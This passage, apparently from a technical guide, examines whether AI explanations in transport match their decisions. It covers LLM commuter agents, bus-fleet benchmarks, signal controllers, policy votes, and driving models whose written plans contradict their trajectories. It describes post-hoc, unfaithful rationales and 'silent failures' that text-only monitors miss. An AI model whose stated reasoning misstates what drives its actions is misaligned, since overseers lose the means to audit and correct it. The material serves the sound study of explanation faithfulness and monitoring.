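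Wang and colleagues take the variety of the reasons as a sign that the agents can mimic human decision-making. Some of their other results suggest that the agents were more likely giving stock reasons than individual ones. Several agents wrote that they would add some randomness, and one gave itself a 70% chance of taking route 2. But the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero, so no such draw took place. Other agents cited their personalities, such as being risk-averse. Yet agents with different profiles behaved much alike after similar experiences, and those run on GPT-4o tended to all pick the same route.

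In one printed example, route 1 had taken 6 minutes the previous day and route 2 had taken 38. Each route took 6 minutes plus 2 for every driver on it, so all sixteen commuters must have been on route 2. The GPT-4o agent switched to route 1, citing "the need for randomness" and route 2's recent slowness. If the other fifteen reasoned the same way, the queue moved to route 1. Travel times in this scenario varied nearly four times as much as with human participants in a laboratory.

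### Changing only the traveller's gender

A planner can run a counterfactual test on such explanations with pairs of prompts. Suppose the agency uses an LLM that always gives the same answer to the same description. It describes 100 Route 12 riders to the model and asks how each would travel on Sundays without the bus. The descriptions include age, gender, car ownership, trip purpose and the time and cost of each alternative. The agency then changes only the gender in each description and asks again.

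The predicted mode changes for 20 of the 100 riders. The agency reads the explanations for those 20 and finds that two mention gender. The other 18 cite travel time, cost or the lack of a car.

share of predictions changed by gender = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

share of those whose explanation omits gender = (20 − 2) ÷ 20 = 90%

This test follows the same logic as the experiments with planted hints, but nothing has to be planted because gender is an ordinary part of the input. It gives the agency good evidence that the explanations leave out something that changed the predictions. However, 20 cases are too few to estimate the omission rate precisely. If they are a random sample of the predictions that gender would change, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

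The test is only weak evidence that the model ignored gender for the 80 riders whose predictions stayed the same. Changing the gender might have taken the model from near certainty that a rider would drive to a marginal preference for driving, so that another change in the description could alter the prediction. Gender might also matter only for trips after dark, which a list of daytime trips would miss. If the descriptions include first names, the model may infer gender from the name despite the edited word.

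Counting mentions also takes some judgement. "A 34-year-old woman without a car would take a taxi" mentions gender without claiming that it made a difference. The agency should decide whether such mentions count before reading the explanations. The other 18 explanations may be partly true, since travel time could also have influenced those predictions.

Chance variation between answers would weaken this result, just as it complicates the Route 12 test. If 8 of 100 predictions changed when the agency repeated the original descriptions unedited, it could attribute only about 12 of the 20 changes to gender, and it wouldn't know which 12. The 90% would then no longer measure how often explanations omitted an influence, so the agency would need repeated runs here too.

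The importance of the 20 changes depends on their direction and on how the agency uses the forecast. If ten riders switch from walking to driving and ten others switch from driving to walking, the predicted number of cars stays the same. If all 20 switch to driving, the agency's traffic forecast depends heavily on gender, which the explanations rarely mention. Using gender might make the forecast more accurate, because men and women may travel differently. Omitting it from the explanation is a fault either way, but whether to use gender in the forecast is the agency's decision.

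### Engineering answers that are right for the wrong reason

Many transport questions have a correct answer, so an expert can mark the reasoning as well as the result. Syed, Light and colleagues (2024) did this for seven models in *Benchmarking the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Transportation System Engineering*, using TransportBench, a set of 140 undergraduate problems from two courses at the University of Illinois. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 67.1% correct. The models are long out of date, but the mistakes the experts found in their reasoning are still instructive.

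One problem is to work out how many buses a line needs when a round trip takes 68 minutes and buses leave every 10 minutes during rush hours and every 30 minutes otherwise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 68 by 10 and rounded up to 7, which is correct. Syed and colleagues then lengthened the round trip to 92 minutes and shortened each rush hour period to one hour. The model used the same method and answered 10, but the correct answer is 8.

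The method assumes that the 10-minute service has been running for at least a full round trip. That was true in the original problem, but a one-hour rush is shorter than a 92-minute trip. If the rush lasts from 7 to 8 am, the eight buses still out at 8 am are those that left at 6:30, at 7:00 and every 10 minutes from then until 8:00. A reviewer who checked only the original answer would have approved a method that overestimates the next line's fleet by two buses.

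The second version also works as a counterfactual test of the explanation, which passes because the model's stated method leads to 10, the answer it gave. The explanation was probably faithful, even though the method was wrong. This is fairly good for an engineer, because a faithful account of a bad method shows what to fix.

Another problem is more like the sentence about Route 12 because it includes a reason. It states that a vehicle's air resistance eventually exceeds its rolling resistance as it speeds up, because air resistance depends on speed and rolling resistance does not. The conclusion is true, but the reason is false, since rolling resistance also rises at high speeds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the whole statement true, but found the error when the researchers told it to think about rolling resistance at different speeds. A reviewer who agrees with the recommendation to cut Route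 12 could miss a bad reason in the same way.

The order of the answer and the reasoning also mattered. One true-or-false question was whether traffic density equals one divided by headway, the time between successive vehicles. It doesn't, because the relationship also involves speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned first and answered correctly, but when the researchers added "Explain your answer", it answered "True" first and then defended that answer. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, started with the wrong answer and corrected it only when told to reason first. Two examples don't establish a rule, but they are consistent with post-hoc reasoning.

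Asking a model to review its own work was not a reliable safeguard. When Syed and colleagues replied to each true-or-false answer with "Carefully check your solutions", Gemini 1.5 Pro changed 31 of its 52 correct answers to wrong ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 16 of 53, and GPT-4 changed only 4 of 43. In one case Claude 3.5 Sonnet apologised for an error it had not made and fluently explained the opposite conclusion.

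Later studies look at consistency in public transport specifically, including *Measuring What Matters* (Veeramani, Thapa and Naseem, 2025). A planner can also check consistency without knowing the right answers. For example, neither a shorter rush hour nor a faster round trip should increase the number of buses a line needs. If an assistant's answers break such a rule, its explanations can't all be correct, even if each one sounds sensible.

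### A reason for each green light

A traffic signal controller repeatedly chooses a phase, a group of movements that get a green light together. Systems such as LLMLight and Traffic-R1 give an LLM a description of the traffic at an intersection and let it choose the phase, and the LLM can state a reason each time. *EvoSignal* (2026) points out that this stated reason doesn't reveal the model's complete decision rule and may not faithfully explain the choice.

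Software can still check much of the rationale against traffic data. Suppose the model writes that north–south should get the green light because its queue is the longest and the road beyond the intersection has room. The software can compare the stated queue with the detector counts and the stated free space with the downstream readings, then check that the chosen phase matches the conclusion. It can do this for every decision, which no engineer could do for a signal that decides every 30 seconds.

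These checks would catch invented queues and contradictory steps, but not a controller that simply keeps the current phase going while describing the traffic accurately. Detecting that requires a counterfactual test on the queue counts.

EvoSignal avoids the problem by having the LLM write a control program in advance, then running the signals without the LLM. During development, a simulator measures how well the program handles traffic, and the LLM revises the code using the results. After 200 rounds, the system keeps the program with the best score. At each decision, that program extracts features such as waiting vehicles, approaching vehicles and the time since each phase last ran. It uses these to give every phase a priority score, may adjust the scores for conditions elsewhere in the network, and picks the phase with the highest score.

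An engineer can read the code to see why a phase got the green light. In a simplified example with invented scores, north–south gets 12 points for waiting vehicles and 6 for the time since its last green light, while east–west gets 15 for waiting vehicles and none for time. North–south wins by 18 to 15, but would lose by 15 to 12 without the points for time. The explanation "North–south got the green light because it had waited longer" is therefore faithful, and the engineer can confirm it exactly by rerunning the code. The same procedure works on the real programs, which use more complicated rules.

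This transparency did not obviously reduce performance. In simulations of five traffic scenarios in the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou, the main program cut waiting time by 16.8% to 49.2% compared with the best of twelve other controllers, three of which used LLMs. It ranked between first and fifth on travel time. Its advantages were less consistent in heavier traffic, and the experiments did not include real streets.

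Although the code is readable, the experiments measured whole programs, so they don't show which rules produced the improvement. The researchers also evolved a second program to give more weight to travel time and queues. In one Jinan scenario, it cut average travel time from 278 to 272 seconds but raised waiting time from 34 to 42 seconds. A city can read the code to see how each program makes its choices, but it still has to decide which result it prefers.

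The LLM's commentary on the code also needs checking. The paper warns that the LLM may make "a code change whose behavior differs from the generated explanation". A resident who asks about a red light will probably get a plain-language summary, perhaps written by another LLM, and somebody has to compare that summary with the program.

### Voting on fares, taxes and driver fees

Policy choices are harder to check because they have no single correct answer. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, simulated referendums on how to fund public transport. In the Chicago version, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet played one representative for each of the city's 77 community areas. The 27 policy packages combined three levels each of transit fare, sales tax and a fee for every car trip. Given each package's estimated travel times and costs, the representatives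 reasoned about their area's income, spending and access to transport, then ranked their top five packages.

As a benchmark, Yan and colleagues used a conventional travel model to estimate each package's total utility, a measure of how well off travellers are overall. The representatives did not see these estimates. The last column below shows each package's estimated gain in total utility over Chicago's current policy, as a share of the largest possible gain.

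| Package | Sales tax | Fare | Driver fee | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1% | $1.25 | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o's winner in all ten rounds | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 91% |
| Claude 3.5's winner in six of ten rounds | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 76% |
| Benchmark's best for travellers overall | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 100% |
| Benchmark's best for the worst-off traveller | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 | 88% |

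The models matched the benchmark in choosing low fares, but they chose lower taxes. The same thing happened in Houston, where GPT-4o chose a 0.5% tax in every round and the benchmark tax was 1.5%. These results don't show what residents would want, because the benchmark is itself a model with its own assumptions, and Yan and colleagues did not compare the votes with those of real people.

The prompt might explain some of the aversion to taxes. It described taxes, fares and driver fees as all leaving people with less money, but its only annual figure was for the tax, $200 at the 1% rate for someone who spends $20,000 a year. It had no such figure for the 50-cent fee, which would cost someone who makes two car trips a day $365 a year. Removing the $200 example, or adding the $365 one, would test whether this made a difference. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how the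 prompt's framing affected the votes.

Yan and colleagues analysed the stated reasons only for tone, using software that scores text by its positive and negative words. Tone doesn't show whether a reason is faithful. GPT-4o's reasons were positive throughout, while nearly a third of Claude's were neutral or negative. The researchers suggest that tone may be connected to how widely the votes were spread, but say they can't establish that one caused the other.

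Comparing a model's rationale with its vote reveals more. In one printed example, GPT-4o represented the Loop, Chicago's central business district. It said it favoured lower fares, "moderate driver fees" and a moderate sales tax. One package fits that description exactly, with the lowest fare and the middle level of both the fee and the tax, but GPT-4o ranked it fourth. Its top two choices both had the highest driver fee, and one of them didn't have the lowest fare. This is only one response, and "moderate" is a loose word, but a planner who read only the rationale would have guessed the wrong first choice.

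Researchers can also look for possible influences in the votes themselves. Yan and colleagues used regression to relate the votes to each area's characteristics. When Claude 3.5 was given only an area's name, the votes it produced for areas with more non-white residents tended to favor lower driver fees. This is an association, and race could be a proxy for something else the model has learned about those areas. Because the prompt contains only a name, researchers can't test this by changing an area's racial makeup while keeping its income and car ownership the same.

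In another version, the researchers added local statistics to the prompt. The average driver fee in GPT-4o's first choices rose from $0.51 to $0.72, so the statistics had an effect. It is not known which ones mattered, but a researcher could change a single figure, such as an area's average income, and run the vote again. If the ranking changes, the researcher could then check whether income appears in the rationale.

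## Comparing what a driving model says with what it does

GPT-4o's stated preference for "moderate driver fees" was hard to compare with its vote because nobody had defined "moderate". A driving model's text is easier to compare with its planned trajectory, because the trajectory gives positions in metres at fixed times. For example, software can check a written claim that the car will stop by testing whether the planned speed falls to zero.

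The least demanding check on a driving model's rationale uses software to extract the stated action from the text, derive the actual action from the trajectory, and compare the two. It needs only one run of the model and no access to its internal workings.

Most planning tasks don't allow this check because they have no second output to compare with the text. When the Route 12 assistant recommends cutting Sunday service "because few people ride it", the recommendation is itself the action. A car's trajectory is a separate output that can contradict the text. Driving also has a small set of basic actions, such as braking and steering left, that engineers can define in physical units.

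### Ten models on difficult roads

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) ran this check on ten models in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They used their KITScenes LongTail dataset, which has 1,000 nine-second recordings from roads in south-west Germany, including 400 in the test set. They looked for unusual scenes, such as roadworks, accidents, snow and overtaking at over 100 km/h, because almost any sensible text matches almost any trajectory on an empty straight road.

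Each model plans five seconds ahead. The coherence score covers one speed action and one steering action for the first three seconds, and another of each for the last two. To classify the text, the software uses a small language model to convert each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, then picks the closest of five standard speed actions or five steering actions. It classifies the trajectory using fixed thresholds. At average speeds up to 60 km/h, a change in speed of no more than 0.6 m/s² counts as holding speed, and 2.5 m/s² or more counts as strong braking or acceleration. A car that ends up less than half a metre to the side of its initial heading counts as going straight.

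Suppose a text describes the car slowing slightly and then holding its speed, going straight throughout. The trajectory is straight, but the car's speed falls only from 36 to 30.6 km/h in the first three seconds. This deceleration of 0.5 m/s² is too small to count as slowing, so three of the four actions match and the score is 0.75. A scenario is "fully coherent" only if all four match.

Wagner and colleagues also rated the trajectories on a scale from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert, with about 4 for a safe manoeuvre that ignores the driving instruction. They then used a simple mathematical model of a car to turn the stated actions into a new trajectory, and rated that too. The last column below gives the share of cases, excluding ties, in which the new trajectory scored higher.

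| Model | Type | Fully coherent scenarios | Score of original trajectory | Score of stated actions | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Driving | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0% |
| OneVL | Driving | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8% |
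| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9% |
| Molmo2-ER | Robotics | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1% |

Depending on the model, text and trajectory disagreed about at least one action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. The best planner, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2, matched 56% of individual actions but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenarios. Full coherence is a strict standard because all four actions must match. If the four matches were independent, a 56% rate would make only about 10% of scenarios fully coherent (0.56⁴).

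The highest figure may overstate how often the model's text matches its driving. Cosmos-Reason2 often copied the car's past positions into its answer, and Wagner and colleagues replaced those answers with a straight path at constant speed. If the text also predicted driving straight at constant speed, the two would match even though the model had planned nothing.

### When the text has the better plan

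For eight of the ten models, the stated actions were usually better than the trajectory. In one example, the text describes a partial lane closure ahead and a plan to slow down and steer slightly left, but the trajectory continues straight at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues call this "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", where the decoder is the component that turns a decision into positions.

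Part of the improvement may come from the mathematical model of the car, which the researchers had tuned on expert drives from the same collection. The general-purpose models have no component for planning trajectories and had to write out 25 pairs of coordinates as text, so almost any competent controller might have improved their results. Running the actions from each original trajectory through the same mathematical model would be one way to test this.

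Wagner and colleagues conclude that the text is more trustworthy for auditing than people assume. It may well show whether a model understood the scene. But the text can describe a sensible plan that the car doesn't follow, and an engineer who uses it to predict where the car will go will then be wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the trajectory depends on the text. They hid the text from the trajectory decoder in both Alpamayo models and stopped AutoVLA from writing any. All three models' planning scores rose slightly, by 0.04 to 0.16 points. OneVL's score fell by 0.06 points when they removed its internal reasoning steps. Most of these changes are close to the variation between repeated runs.

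Another test increased the randomness of the Alpamayo models' word choice until the text was nonsense. Coherence fell much further than planning quality, which suggests that the decoder relies mostly on the camera images. However, one of the printed examples begins "Slow for the" before it breaks down into fragments of code and several alphabets, so the text can still contain a usable instruction. Average planning quality can also hide the text's influence, because a text could change many trajectories without making them better or worse overall.

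### Reading the action correctly

A comparison of a model's text with its trajectory is only as reliable as the interpretation of each. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They set aside 50 pairs because the text was wrong about the scene, unsafe or illogical. In 74 of the remaining 100, the trajectory matched the manoeuvre stated in the text, and in 26 it did not.

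That is far more agreement than the 16% full coherence that Wagner and colleagues report for the same model. The scenes were different, and Yu and colleagues had removed the worst texts, but the scoring probably matters too. Alpamayo 1.5 typically writes one sentence about one manoeuvre, such as keeping its distance from the car ahead. In 40 of the 150 pairs, the text stated no decision about speed. Wagner and colleagues' score requires two speed actions and two steering actions, and their software always picks the closest label, even if the text mentions no such action. The low figures for the Alpamayo models may therefore partly reflect actions the text never mentioned, rather than stated actions the model did not carry out.

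Curved roads cause a different error. Text that matches the car's trajectory can seem to contradict it when sideways movement is measured from the car's initial heading. In one case, the text stated that the car would nudge left to avoid a trash bin. The car moved from 0.96 metres right of its lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road bent right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading.

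Yu and colleagues built automatic monitors to find the 26 mismatches. One monitor matched phrases to fixed thresholds and caught 9, with 13 false alarms. The best monitor gave Claude Opus 5.5 the car's position relative to the lane and caught 21, with 4 false alarms. They did not measure its speed, but with another LLM, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a typical verdict took 3.75 seconds, while the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The phrase-matching monitor took about two thousandths of a second, so it could check every plan, but an accurate monitor is harder to run in time.

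A mismatch between a driving model's text and its trajectory can be a useful warning even if nobody knows the cause. Of the 26 mismatched trajectories, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%). The sample is small, and the two unsafe trajectories that matched show that a match doesn't guarantee safety.

### Stated stops and silent failures

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (May 2026), Mayumu, Deng and Mukala studied an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, changing only the random seed. Their checks used keywords to find the objects and actions in each text.

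The entity check compares the objects mentioned in the text with labelled objects recorded within half a second of the prediction. The score is the number of objects that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. If the text mentions only the car ahead and the labels include that car and a pedestrian, the score is one half. The average score was 35.3%. In 94 runs the text left out a pedestrian, but the check includes anyone up to 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to the side. Some of these pedestrians may have been on a pavement behind the car, and an explanation could reasonably leave them out.

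The action check uses these thresholds:

- A stated stop requires a final planned speed below 0.5 metres per second.
- A stated slowdown requires deceleration of more than 1 m/s².
- A stated turn requires more than 1 metre of sideways movement in the right direction.

The trajectory failed this test in 37.9% of cases where the text stated a stop and 31% where it stated a slowdown. It always passed when the text stated lane-keeping or a small sideways adjustment. Mayumu and colleagues think the decoder handles sideways movement better than stated plans for speed.

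Some of the failed stops may have been stops in progress. A car that approaches a distant red light at 50 km/h and brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², needs just over nine seconds to stop. Alpamayo 1.5 plans trajectories that last only 6.4 seconds, and at the end of that time the car is still moving at about 4 metres per second. It therefore fails the test, although the text was accurate. A fairer check would also test whether the car is braking hard enough to stop before the light.

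Mayumu and colleagues then blurred the front camera images, covered a tenth of each, and ran the model again. In 83.4% of 265 valid runs, both the text and the trajectory changed, which they count as faithful. In 14.3%, only the trajectory changed. They call these runs "silent failures" because anyone monitoring only the text would miss them.

Random variation makes both figures hard to interpret. In 88 of the 100 scenes, the text differed between runs that changed only the random seed, so much of the "faithful" 83.4% could come from text that would have changed anyway. The trajectory decoder is also partly random, so the blur may not have caused some of the silent failures. Others may be harmless, since an explanation such as "slow for the car ahead" can remain accurate when the trajectory shifts slightly. Repeated runs on the clear images would measure how much the text and trajectory vary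 without blur.

### A formula that decoration can satisfy

The same paper offers a mathematical condition that a perfectly faithful model should meet:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

Here R is the text, T the trajectory and X the scene. The left side, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the trajectory when the reader already knows the scene. Mayumu and colleagues reason that a faithful text follows from the scene, so it should add nothing. The quantity is a difference between two uncertainties, written H:

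I(R; T | X) = H(T | X) − H(T | X, R)

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and a model waits behind it half the time and passes it half the time. Someone who knows only the scene has one bit of uncertainty about what the model will do, the same as for a coin toss. If the model always writes "driving with care", the reader still has one bit of uncertainty after reading it. The text therefore removes 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so an explanation that doesn't help predict the action fully meets the condition.

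Suppose instead that the model first writes either "wait" or "pass", and its decoder always follows that text. A reader of the text then knows what the car will do, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The model fails the condition even though its text controls the car, which is what an engineer would want, while the model with the useless text passes. A model with no randomness also passes, whatever it writes, because the scene alone determines the trajectory.

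Reversing the condition wouldn't fix the problem, because the quantity measures association and faithfulness depends on causation. A model that chose its trajectory first and then wrote a matching text would also score one bit.

As evidence for their approach, Mayumu and colleagues report that runs with low scores on the entity and action checks had 34.5% larger trajectory errors. Low scores are therefore a useful warning sign, but this result doesn't test the condition. Scene difficulty could be a confounder, because a confusing junction may lead to both a poor description and a poor trajectory.

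### Training the trajectory to obey

Developers can measure the gap between a model's statements and its driving, and they can also try to remove it through training. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) built a model that commits to one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as slowing to 4 metres per second. The decision then goes to the component that plans the trajectory.

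A planner can learn to ignore the decision it receives, because ordinary training data contains one expert trajectory for each scene, which the planner can learn to copy from the images. Zhang and colleagues therefore created alternative trajectories by keeping the expert's route and changing the speed along it, and discarded those that would cause a collision or break certain traffic rules. The planner then had to produce different trajectories for the same scene and needed the decision to determine which one.

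In simulated driving on ten routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision contradicted its planned trajectory on 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When Zhang and colleagues trained Commit2Drive without the alternative trajectories, its rate rose to about 25%. They also forced each decision in turn on recorded scenes. Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the forced decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. This result is stronger evidence than agreement alone because it shows that the decision determines the planned speed.

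The comparison also corrected for chance. The text and trajectory from ORION, another driving model, contradicted each other about whether to yield on 23.8% of frames. The rate would have been about 25% if the two were unrelated but each indicated yielding equally often. Dividing the observed rate by the chance rate gives 0.97 for ORION, where 1 means no relationship. Commit2Drive scored 0.03 for its speed decisions.

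The 1.8% figure covers speed but not steering, and the rule that grades the trajectories is the same one Zhang and colleagues used to train them. They describe the consistency as learned, not guaranteed. The car also does not always follow the planned trajectory, because the model replans constantly. On 52.4% of frames, the stated decision did not match what the car did over the next 2.5 seconds.

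The finding that the text usually has the better plan does not hold for MindDrive. Zhang and colleagues found that when MindDrive's stated decision and trajectory conflicted on recorded scenes, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the trajectory in 13%. They attribute this to later training that mainly rewards the trajectory. The Alpamayo models were the strongest planners in Wagner and colleagues' comparison, and their trajectories were also usually better than their stated plans. So the more reliable output is probably whichever one the developers trained better, and an engineer has to measure this for each model.

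### The right action for the wrong reason

Suppose a car approaches a red light with a cyclist on its right. The model's text is "slowing for the cyclist", and the trajectory slows. The comparison passes, but it would also pass if the car were braking only for the light, because the check covers the action and not the stated reason. Wagner and colleagues explicitly separate the two in their prompt for the robotics and general-purpose models, which must choose an action from a fixed list and then give a reason. The coherence score covers only the action.

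A driving model's written reasoning can agree with its trajectory because both depend on the same camera images. OneVL had the highest full coherence of the four driving models, at 39.1%, yet its written reasoning cannot influence its trajectory. The model plans from internal steps that come before the text, and a separate component writes the text.

A driving model's text can match its actions even when the meaning of the text has little influence on them. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION's text matched its planned changes in speed more consistently than the texts of two Alpamayo models matched theirs. But when they inserted a text that made ORION brake, the text had nearly the same effect with its words scrambled. Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its planned changes in speed less often, but the meaning of the text did influence its speed.

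To find out whether the cyclist mattered, an engineer has to change something, for example by editing the stated reason or removing the cyclist from the scene, as in the causal tests in *CausalDriveBench* (2026). The forced decisions in Commit2Drive show that "slow" made the car plan to slow, but they don't show whether the light or the cyclist led the model to choose "slow".

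## Changing the stated reason to see whether the decision changes

An engineer who doubts that "slowing for the cyclist" affected the car's trajectory can replace those words with a reason that means the opposite before the model plans. If the model still plans the same trajectory, the original words probably had little effect on it. Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test by adding errors to a model's written reasoning steps. Their model chose from a short list of answers, so it was easy to see whether the answer had changed. A trajectory nearly always changes a little, so the engineer has to measure how far it moved and compare that distance with a baseline.

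In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do both and applied it to four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

### Edit, plan again, subtract, scale

The camera images, the car's recent motion and any driving instructions stay the same while the text changes. For each scene, the procedure is:

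1. Let the model write its text and plan a trajectory.
2. Put the same text back in through the editing software and plan again, to check that the software works.
3. Edit the text and have the model plan a new trajectory with the same random seed.
4. Measure how far the new trajectory is from the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a harmless paraphrase, and subtract the change it causes.
6. Blank the cameras, measure how far that moves the trajectory, and express the result of step 5 as a share of it.

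Manalu and colleagues used five edits:

| Edit | What the model receives instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | A sentence about resuming speed at a toll gate disappears |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length | A sentence about keeping the lane becomes rows of dots |
| Swap | A decision sentence from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow the car ahead |
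| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear |
| Rewrite | Another LLM's version with a different decision | Nudging left around a truck on the right becomes nudging right around a truck on the left |

The distance in step 4 is the average displacement error (ADE). It pairs the points that two trajectories reach at the same moment, measures the gap between each pair in metres, and averages the gaps:

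ADE(A, B) = (1/H) × Σ ‖Aₜ − Bₜ‖

Here Aₜ and Bₜ are the two positions at time t, and H is the number of points. If two three-point trajectories are 0, 1 and 2 metres apart at successive points, the ADE is 1 metre. Researchers normally use ADE to compare a planned path with a human driver's, and a larger value means worse planning. In this study both paths come from the same model, so a larger value means only that the edit changed the path more.

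The effect of an edit is then:

effect = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

The subtraction matters because a model may react to any new wording. Suppose the paraphrase "reduce speed because of the bicycle" moves the path by 0.30 metres and "speed up, the road is clear" moves it by 0.35 metres. Without the paraphrase, the engineer would attribute all 0.35 metres to the change in meaning, but subtracting the paraphrase's effect leaves only 0.05 metres.

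Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its trajectory 0.639 metres more than paraphrasing did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the scaled effect of rewriting is 0.639 divided by 3.28, or 19.5%. The same calculation gives 18.3% for negation (0.600 metres), 14.5% for a swapped sentence (0.475), 3.0% for filler (0.098) and 0.2% for deletion (0.005).

### Missing text and changed meaning

Here are all the results on that scale. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded drives.

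| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |

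AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing text than to changed meaning. Across their three rows, deletion and filler average about 16%, while the three edits that change the meaning average about 3%. ORION's negative figure means a rewritten decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. The pattern is less clear for AutoVLA, where rewriting had about half the effect of filler or somewhat more.

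Nguyen and colleagues found even odder behaviour in ORION. When they inserted text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light ahead, the model planned to travel slightly further in the next three seconds. When they replaced its text in each of three answers with the word "depicts" repeated 150 times, it planned to travel 3.7 metres less.

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting the text has almost no effect, which helps to explain why the model's planning barely changed when Wagner and colleagues hid the text from its trajectory decoder. The text may mostly repeat what the images already support, so removing it takes little away, while a contradictory text can still move the car off its path. An engineer who tested only deletion could therefore wrongly conclude that the text has no influence.

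Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo 1.5 but responded strongly only to rewriting. NVIDIA gave Alpamayo 1.5 extra training to make its trajectories agree with its text, which is a likely reason for the difference.

ADE measures how far the path moves but not in which direction, so a car that swerves left scores the same as one that swerves right, even if the edited text said to go right. The subtraction has a similar problem. If the paraphrase moves the path one metre left and the rewrite moves it one metre right, the measured effect is zero. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by measuring whether the planned path became longer or shorter. On an empty simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5's path changed in ways that matched the text. Text about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the path by an average of 0.35 metres over two seconds, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08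 metres.

### Taking the object out of the picture

The edits that change meaning always change the stated decision, and usually the reason too. Like the forced decisions in Commit2Drive, these edits can't show whether the truck or the cyclist mattered.

Manalu and colleagues' second test gets closer to that by changing the images. In every relevant frame, they outlined the object named in a model's text as its reason, then used an image-editing model to replace it with plausible background and remove shadows and reflections. Annotators rated samples of the edits 4.61 out of 5 on average. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. This time the models generated both new text and new trajectories.

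The new text consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, but the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated text about nudging right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, the text changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

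The result for the text is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass, because any model that describes what is visible will stop mentioning a truck that is no longer there, whether or not the truck affected its driving. A stronger test would also remove something irrelevant, such as a car parked across the street, and check that this changes the trajectory less.

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) had models watch accident videos and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Masking an object that played a part in the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as masking one that did not, whereas people changed their decisions only when the relevant object disappeared. The models were small, and they may have reacted to the mask itself, which is cruder than a realistic removal. Still, a change in a model's decision after an object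 is removed is weak evidence for its stated reason until someone has also tried removing a different object.

In the scene with the cyclist and the red light, the car may slow for the light even without the cyclist, so the engineer would also have to turn the light green in both versions.

### Left, right and curved roads

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without any editing, whether a model's trajectory ended on the left or right when its text stated a move to that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

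AutoVLA's high score is surprising for a model that reacts so little to the meaning of its text. The score may be high because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could determine both the text and the path. Its left and right paths ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns.

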